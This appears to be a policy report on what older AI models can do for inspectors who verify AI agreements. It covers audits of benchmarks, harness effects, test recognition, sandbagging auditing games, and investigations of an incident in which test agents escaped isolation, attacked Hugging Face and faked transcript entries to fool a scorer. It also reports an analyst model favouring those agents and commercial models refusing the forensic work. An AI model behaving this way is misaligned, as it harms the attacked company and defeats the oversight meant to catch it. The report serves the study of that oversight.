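OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows more clearly what models and people each contributed. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, to replace an older one that had leaked into training data. In the later audit, an automated filter first read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, then investigated each flagged task several times and could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code. A researcher made the final judgment. In parallel, five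 software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27%) broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34%) broken. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any task the agents had flagged. The agents therefore raised few false alarms, but they missed at least a fifth of what the engineers found. OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks the filter had let through, so both counts may be too low.

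The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. To find such a fault, a reviewer has to notice what a test leaves out. Inspectors face a similar problem when a log is missing from a developer's file.

OpenAI argues that faults in tests have recently become easier to find because more capable models can inspect the material in greater depth. It sells the agents it used and published no comparison with older ones. But the claim is plausible, and it makes this the clearest case in which a newer model would have helped.

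Faulty tasks matter most when the tested models are strong. Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are faulty and fail even correct solutions, and two models solve 90% and 99% of the rest. Their overall scores are 63% and 69%. The second model's odds of success are 11 times as high on the sound tasks, but only 1.3 times as high on the full test. A verifier using such a test might miss a large advance by a developer.

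Errors in a benchmark can also raise scores. The best models passed 80% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but reviewers considered only 66% to 73% of those tasks sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this. Copying may explain more of it, because The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had taken solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

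A verifier could rent the best closed model to check a public test, since nothing in the test is confidential. It would need its own model to check a secret test, and more hours from human experts to catch what that model misses.

### The software around the model

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. An unsuitable one can hide much of what a model can do. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. On the same games, it scored 99.9% in a second harness that preserves its internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The second harness also cost less to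 run, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had found the same problem in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

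OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation. Other developers' models may gain as much. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, reached 99.95% in its harness. The claim comes from the harness's own makers, and their software may do some of the work that the official test leaves to the model.

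The effect also appears in programming. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares a minimal harness with the best outside harnesses on a programming benchmark. In late 2024, a better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a minimal harness did not match the previous generation's model in the best one. An evaluator with a poor harness could therefore have wrongly concluded that a new model was weaker than its predecessor. The difference between harnesses had shrunk by UK AISI's latest tests, though it isn't clear why.

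A stronger evaluator model would have done little to solve this problem. ARC Prize had already examined how GPT-5.5 failed at the games, and OpenAI says it saw similar confusion in Sol. OpenAI could connect the confusion to the settings because it knew how it had trained the model to use its memory. Outsiders lack that knowledge, so they need the developer's documentation or the harness the developer itself uses. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for outside assessors before the Sol tests, and an agreement could require developers to provide one.

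ARC Prize has good reason to keep its Standard harness, which lets it compare all models under the same conditions. But a verifier enforcing a limit on ability needs to know the most that a model can do with any software a user could plausibly build, so it should test several harnesses and use the highest score. However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that its second harness preserves. An evaluator who gets the full score with such a harness may lose the evidence that would reveal cheating, unless the developer also provides the raw reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR.

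### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test or deliberately do worse. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half, so a model that guesses scores 0.5.

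The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

This difference could create a blind spot. Suppose inspectors use an open-weight model to check whether their tests look realistic before they give them to a developer's model. When asked which of two sessions is a test and which is real, a model that scores 0.80 is wrong 20% of the time, and one that scores 0.89 is wrong 11% of the time. The stronger model would therefore recognise some tests that the inspectors' model mistakes for real sessions. A newer model would help, but no model can show which tests an unreleased and still more capable model will recognise.

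Li and colleagues found that the method's best questions for one model can fail with another, and that using a fixed set of questions lowered measured scores by up to 0.08. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, since a model could hide its awareness by lying. The scores show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers this unprompted or acts on it.

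Evaluators have also measured how often models mention being tested. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates give only a minimum for how often models recognise a test. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly behave as though they were unaware of them.

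According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. With a newer model of its own, the evaluator could have counted these remarks more accurately, but it still would not have known how the frontier model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

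Access to weights offers a more direct approach. Researchers have found signals of test awareness in the internal activity of open-weight models, and several teams have changed models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening such signals. Inspectors with a developer's weights could weaken the signal and see whether the model acts differently. Even without the weights, they could compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its real use if the developer cooperated.

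### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough public experiment on sandbagging, a game between two teams at UK AISI. A red team prepared five models. Two performed well on certain tests only if the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had to decide which models were sandbagging.

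In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models.

Reading the transcripts failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Their wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes, so they contained no obvious clue. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did better on one sandbagger, but the odd habits set off false alarms.

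In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the honest models sometimes improved too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Whether those false alarms matter depends on what the rule prohibits. Inspectors enforcing a limit on ability need to know what the model can do, and its score after training on one example is good evidence of that whether or not the model is honest. But they would need to show that the model had deliberately underperformed before accusing its developer of deception.

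The correct answers came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than those under test. A verifier whose own model is weaker than the developer's would have to get them elsewhere. But since one correct answer was enough, a human expert could write it, and the verifier's lag would hardly matter. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that the method may not work for open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer. It adds that models with password locks may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

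The game did not test whether a stronger model would have read the transcripts better. Some of UK AISI's other work suggests it might. In that work, monitors that read a model's output became less accurate as tasks got harder, because they could not always distinguish deliberate failure from an honest mistake. A monitor that can solve the task itself should be better at telling them apart. But the red team's imitation of a weaker model would probably fool it too, since the imitated mistakes were realistic.

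More access to the model's internals did not always help either. Probes worked well on small models across all levels of difficulty, but became less accurate when a larger model did a long task with tools. UK AISI also found that probes were less accurate on models trained to sandbag than on models prompted to sandbag, and a cheating developer would probably use training.

None of this shows that current models sandbag unprompted. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests with an automated monitor and found no model that reasoned about underperforming, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor would have missed a model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning.

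METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether they have, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

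The ratings below are judgments based on these cases, and the first column of remedies assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Failure | Newer model | Human experts | More access | Better tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run out of hard tasks | Little help | Needed to write and time tasks | No help | The main remedy |
| Evaluators miss cheating | Probably helps | Needed to confirm flags | Helps, through the model's raw reasoning | Help, by closing loopholes |
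| Cheating leaves the score in doubt | No help | Help to repair tasks | Little help | The main remedy, with new runs |
| The answer key contains errors | Helps, but misses some | Needed, and find more | No help | Result from the review |
| The harness understates the model | Little help | Help to try other set-ups | The main remedy, through the developer's settings | Little help |
| The model recognises the test | Helps to screen tests | Unknown | Helps, through weights and logs of real use | Help, if more realistic |
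| The model underperforms on purpose | Untested | Can write a correct answer | The main remedy, through the right to train the model | Little help |

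## Investigations and code searches done with older models

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, most of which ran on a stronger, unreleased model. Within hours the company knew most of what the agents had done. It did not learn who had sent them or how many there were, mainly because it lacked the necessary records. Searches for software flaws are a firmer test, because running the code shows whether a model is right. Older models do well when told where to look but are much less reliable when they have to search a large program alone.

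### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and published a first account three days later, before it knew whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and that this system detected the break-in. Staff then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

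Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) names as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. They refused because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the log, which contained stolen passwords, stayed on the company's systems.

GLM-5.2 was then a month old. CAISI (2026) said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but on the UK institute's short cyber tasks it was about four months behind the closed frontier. Hugging Face ran a version that stores each parameter in about four bits, half as many as in the version CAISI tested, so the model it used may have been slightly weaker than GLM-5.2's published scores suggest.

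There was already some sign that the model could do this kind of work. In June, eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had been competitive when two security firms tested it on finding flaws and investigating incidents. One of the firms, Graphistry, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to someone who wanted "frontier-like" results.

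Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. It had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. At two minutes per action, a person would need almost 600 hours to read them all. Hugging Face says its AI tools did in hours what would usually take days.

Decoding was the most valuable step. The agents had moved data in pieces that they scrambled with a key and compressed. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that the team recovered after reproducing the key. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to unscramble and decode the data and to build the program for staff to browse the results. A company has to cancel every stolen password, and finding only a quarter of them is close to useless, so this was a large gain from a model well short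 of the frontier.

The job also suited a weaker model because wrong answers are easy to detect. Data unscrambled with the wrong key is noise that will not decompress, and the agents' messages carried a checksum, a short number that won't match the text if the text is wrong. The staff could therefore trust the decoded text even if they did not trust GLM-5.2.

Other questions had no such check. The agents had scattered pieces of their test's code around the company's machines, and these looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, says on the website of the training organisation SANS that the team couldn't tell the two apart and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding can make a company safe even if it never learns what the code was, but inspectors would need to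 know, because they have to say whether a developer broke a rule.

Nearly all of this comes from Hugging Face, the victim. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem (2026) relied on a first-hand account from the company's team, and noze points out that no outside forensic firm had confirmed the timeline. Hugging Face has also had to correct one part of the timeline. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered actions span four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of those inside the company's systems.

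### The investigation inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the same attack from OpenAI's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Hugging Face had never seen either set of records.

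OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart while they took ExploitGym, a test of how well they could turn software flaws into working attacks. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had got their answers, so some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The investigators found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set.

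Nobody could have read all this in six days. If the average transcript had three million tokens, the set had about four billion. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents that delegated work to further agents, and spent roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. At the $4 an hour per chip assumed earlier, that would pay for more than a year's rental of a server able to run GLM-5.2. Speed was also a constraint. OpenAI first allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute and later 400 million. One pass through four billion tokens takes 100 minutes at the first rate and ten at the second. A verifier whose single server reads 20,000 tokens a second would need more than two days for the same pass, and an investigation needs many passes.

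OpenAI's filters hindered this investigation too, until the company gave the investigators access without them, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial. OpenAI was willing to do this because it wanted the investigation to succeed, but inspectors who rent a model from a company under suspicion would have to ask that company for the same access.

### How the analyst model went wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol was a far stronger analyst than GLM-5.2, but it still made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and frequently failed to highlight the most important findings.

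The model's accounts also tended to favour the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound too bad, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. An inspector who asks a model to review an earlier analysis may therefore get the same bias again.

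Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Both claims may well be right, and together they suggest that a verifier should spend its human hours rereading the passages behind each important finding. Rereading will not always be enough. The investigators took "PHASEONE", a word that appears throughout the messages, for a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

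The investigators' most serious caveat is that they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used to investigate, misled them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, so it was partly investigating itself. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They worried in particular that spending hours reading about agents that helped each other cheat might prompt it to do the same.

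On this point GLM-5.2, the weaker investigator, was better placed, because it had no part in the attack and OpenAI didn't make it. It may share Sol's habit of sympathising with the agents it reads about, though nobody has measured this, but it had no earlier cooperation with them to conceal. A verifier with both kinds of model could have the stronger one do the analysis and an unrelated one reread a sample.

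The false entries in the transcripts are the best evidence in either case that a model's ability limited what investigators found. GPT-5.6 Sol found the 96 transcripts in a sweep, but it missed several instances of falsification that the investigators came across in other ways, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They attributed most of these misses to the falsification being complex and happening in background processes that the model struggled to follow, although gaps in the transcripts may have contributed. An older model would presumably have missed more.

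All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" where the command should have printed "REAL". More careful falsifications would have been harder to spot, so an investigator can't conclude much from finding only clumsy ones. The investigators do argue against large hidden tampering, because they would have expected to see some moderately skilled attempts first.

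Inspectors can estimate how much such a sweep has missed by running a second one independently. Suppose the first finds 96 cases, the second finds 80, and 64 appear in both. The second sweep caught two-thirds of the cases the first had found. If it also caught two-thirds of all cases, there are about 120 in total. The two sweeps together found 112, so they missed about eight. This estimate assumes that cases one model misses are no harder for the other to find. If both models tend to miss the same cases, their findings will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low.

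### What Hugging Face missed, and why

The two investigations differed in the model, the records, the questions, the time available and the people, so comparing them is not a controlled test. A controlled comparison would need four investigations, with each model working on each set of records, and only two took place. Neither used a frontier model, since OpenAI had described the research model behind most of the attack as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, one can identify the records that would have resolved most of the differences in their findings.

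| Question | Hugging Face, with GLM-5.2 | METR and Redwood, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do inside Hugging Face? | About 17,600 actions, with times and passwords touched | Main steps only | Different questions |
| Which models were they? | Unknown until OpenAI came forward | About 95% the research model, 5% Sol | Records |
| How many agents took part? | A "swarm" of short-lived machines, no count of agents | About 700 | Mostly records |
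| When did it start? | First recovered action on 9 July | Main message board on 8 July | Records |
| Why did they attack? | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Records |
| Did they falsify evidence? | Could not tell test code from rootkits | False entries in at least 7% of transcripts | Unclear |

The agents' motive is the clearest case. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, by an agent that thought Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. The logs supported that view, since the agents had opened five datasets with solutions in them. But many agents had already worked out that their task was impossible, so a solution was of little use to them, and they wanted a way to fool the scorer. Only their messages and private reasoning showed this, so a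 frontier model with just Hugging Face's logs would probably have made the same mistake.

The correction isn't complete either. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons, and OpenAI, which had all the records, still gives the search for solutions as a reason in its August report.

Hugging Face's logs did support some conclusions about intent. An employee who helped write the timeline told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems included a setting that only simulates the result, so he concluded that they were not trying to break things. The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in anyway. An inspector who sees only actions could easily reach the employee's conclusion without learning that agents had recognised this.

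The investigation at OpenAI also shows how much the available records matter when the model stays the same. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, picked by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They greatly expanded and revised their report using the same analyst model.

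They then tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Inspectors could find omissions in a developer's file the same way, by sampling items from one kind of record and looking for traces of them in another. The model mostly has to match records, so using a much older one should hardly hurt the results.

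A stronger model might have helped Hugging Face by noticing from the logs that hundreds of separate agents were at work, for instance because many repeated each other's steps. It might also have matched the suspicious code to the test it came from, or raised the alarm sooner. Several of the company's security systems produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nothing connected them or raised their priority in time. SANS reports that the early probes had each looked too minor to pass on to a person.

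It is unclear whether any of these was a blind spot, but Hugging Face could largely settle this by giving the same logs to a newer model. The alarm was also late for other reasons. A lower threshold would have alerted someone to the early probes, though it would also have caused more false alarms, and the busiest days of the attack fell on a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

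OpenAI's own record is a reason not to expect too much from the model. OpenAI had some of the best models in the world and all the records, yet it took longer than its victim, Hugging Face, to understand what was happening. OpenAI reports that an alert on 27 June led its staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and the evaluations resumed two days after OpenAI took the store offline. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen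 credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

### Two searches of Firefox

Investigations like these have no answer key, so nobody knows what both teams missed. More can be learned about missed software flaws, because a later, stronger search of the same program shows what an earlier one failed to find.

Two AI models have searched the web browser Firefox for security flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 over two weeks early in the year, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed them. A few weeks later Mozilla searched again with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 more. The two models were about two months apart.

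Mozilla and Anthropic used Mythos Preview on a larger scale, after they had learned from the first round how to run such a search, so one can't conclude that it is twelve times as good at finding flaws. Opus 4.6 might have found some of the 271 if it had kept going. Even so, the result should worry anyone who relies on an older model's clean report. Firefox is among the most thoroughly tested open-source programs in the world, and hundreds of flaws remained even though a model at the public frontier had just searched it.

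### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April started an argument about whether older and smaller models could have found the same flaws. The answer depends heavily on what the models are given. A model given only the faulty function has to judge a page of code, with a strong hint that something is wrong with it, while a model given the whole program must first find that page among many thousands.

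CyberGym, a collection of real flaws that open-source projects have since fixed, is close to the easier end. The model gets the source code and a description of a flaw and has to reproduce the flaw (jyn, *a year to fix security*). Open-weight models show no lag here. Z.ai reports scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

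Three CyberGym scores within a point of each other suggest that the models are near the top of what the test can measure. Anthropic noticed in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving the whole test. So CyberGym can't show whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos 5 on harder tasks, and Z.ai's other results suggest that it doesn't. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 247. But the high CyberGym scores are good news for a verifier, because they mean that a model nine months behind today's best may already be good enough at confirming a flaw that someone has described.

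In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Claude Opus after the Mythos announcement. With Claude Code, the harness Anthropic makes for its own models, the open-weight models fell behind Opus on the harder programs. A better harness closed most of that gap. One open-weight model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout, while GLM-5, built on the same base model, did less well. Iozzo concludes that the later stages of training matter more than architecture.

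A verifier can use both remedies. Z.ai seems to have drawn the same lesson, since Axios reports that it trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws. However, Iozzo's point of comparison was Opus, which Mythos Preview had just far outperformed on Firefox, so a model that matched Opus in April 2026 was still behind the frontier.

Z.ai has also published some evidence about searching whole programs, a list of 2,436 flaws that it says its model found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The list averages about nine flaws per project and shows that a lagging model finds many flaws, but not what it missed or how many false reports people had to discard.

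### False alarms and the harness

A model that labels everything faulty gets full marks on a test with only faulty extracts. To be informative, the test must also include the repaired version of each extract, and the model must label that version sound.

Even a model that is good at both flagging faulty functions and passing sound ones will raise many false alarms when it searches a whole program. Suppose it flags 95% of faulty functions and 5% of sound ones. In a program with 100,000 functions, 50 of them faulty, it would flag about 47 faulty functions and 5,000 sound ones.

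Much of a good harness's work is filtering out those 5,000 false reports. It can have the model write an input that should trigger each supposed flaw, run the program on it, and keep only the reports where the program misbehaves. If this check confirms 80% of the true reports and one in a thousand of the false ones, people receive 38 real flaws and 5 false alarms. The check discards nine real flaws the model had found, but it makes the output usable without a better model.

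Older models look more capable when they search for software flaws than they would in inspection work, because a crash can confirm that a flaw is real. A line of code that switches off a safeguard in one training run out of forty doesn't make anything crash. A verifier could create a similar test for some violations. If the agreement lets it rerun a short stretch of a developer's training with the original settings, it can see whether the safeguard operates, so its model can flag many lines without a person having to check each one. For a claim in a safety report, there is nothing to run, so a person has to read every flag.

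### When someone says where to look

A published security fix reveals almost exactly where the flaw is, because it shows which lines the programmers changed. Anyone who can work out why they changed those lines can attack users who don't have the new version yet. In the October study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 had this kind of help when it attacked six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

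The pointer helped a lagging model do something that would have been far harder without it, in a program where flaws are difficult to find. As a rough comparison with the frontier, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches, with a median of 19 days between a fix and its release. Epoch AI counted releases and Anthropic counted patches, so the results do not show which model did better, but the older kind of model could clearly do the task.

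If a first filter leaves eight inspectors with 300 suspicious items, following up all of them at $1,000 each would cost $300,000. That is a lot to spend on a routine visit, though very little for an agreement between states.

Inspectors will sometimes have such leads. An employee may report which project to look at, or the chips' records may show a week of computing that the developer's log does not explain. These leads help a verifier with an older model more than one with a frontier model, because the older model is worse at searching without them. A verifier with an older model therefore has good reason to fund protected whistleblower channels and detailed chip records as well as newer models.

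Inspectors can also use a violation that someone has already understood to find others. If inspectors in one country discover that a developer has disguised a forbidden run as routine maintenance, they can describe the trick to every other inspector. An old model that would never have identified the trick on its own can then look for it in all its files. This task is similar to CyberGym, except that the model still has to search for the right place, and so will raise false alarms.

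But a security fix makes the flaw unusually easy to find, because the programmers changed the code to repair it. A developer that breaks an agreement will disguise its changes, and may scatter harmless but suspicious ones around them to use up the inspectors' time.
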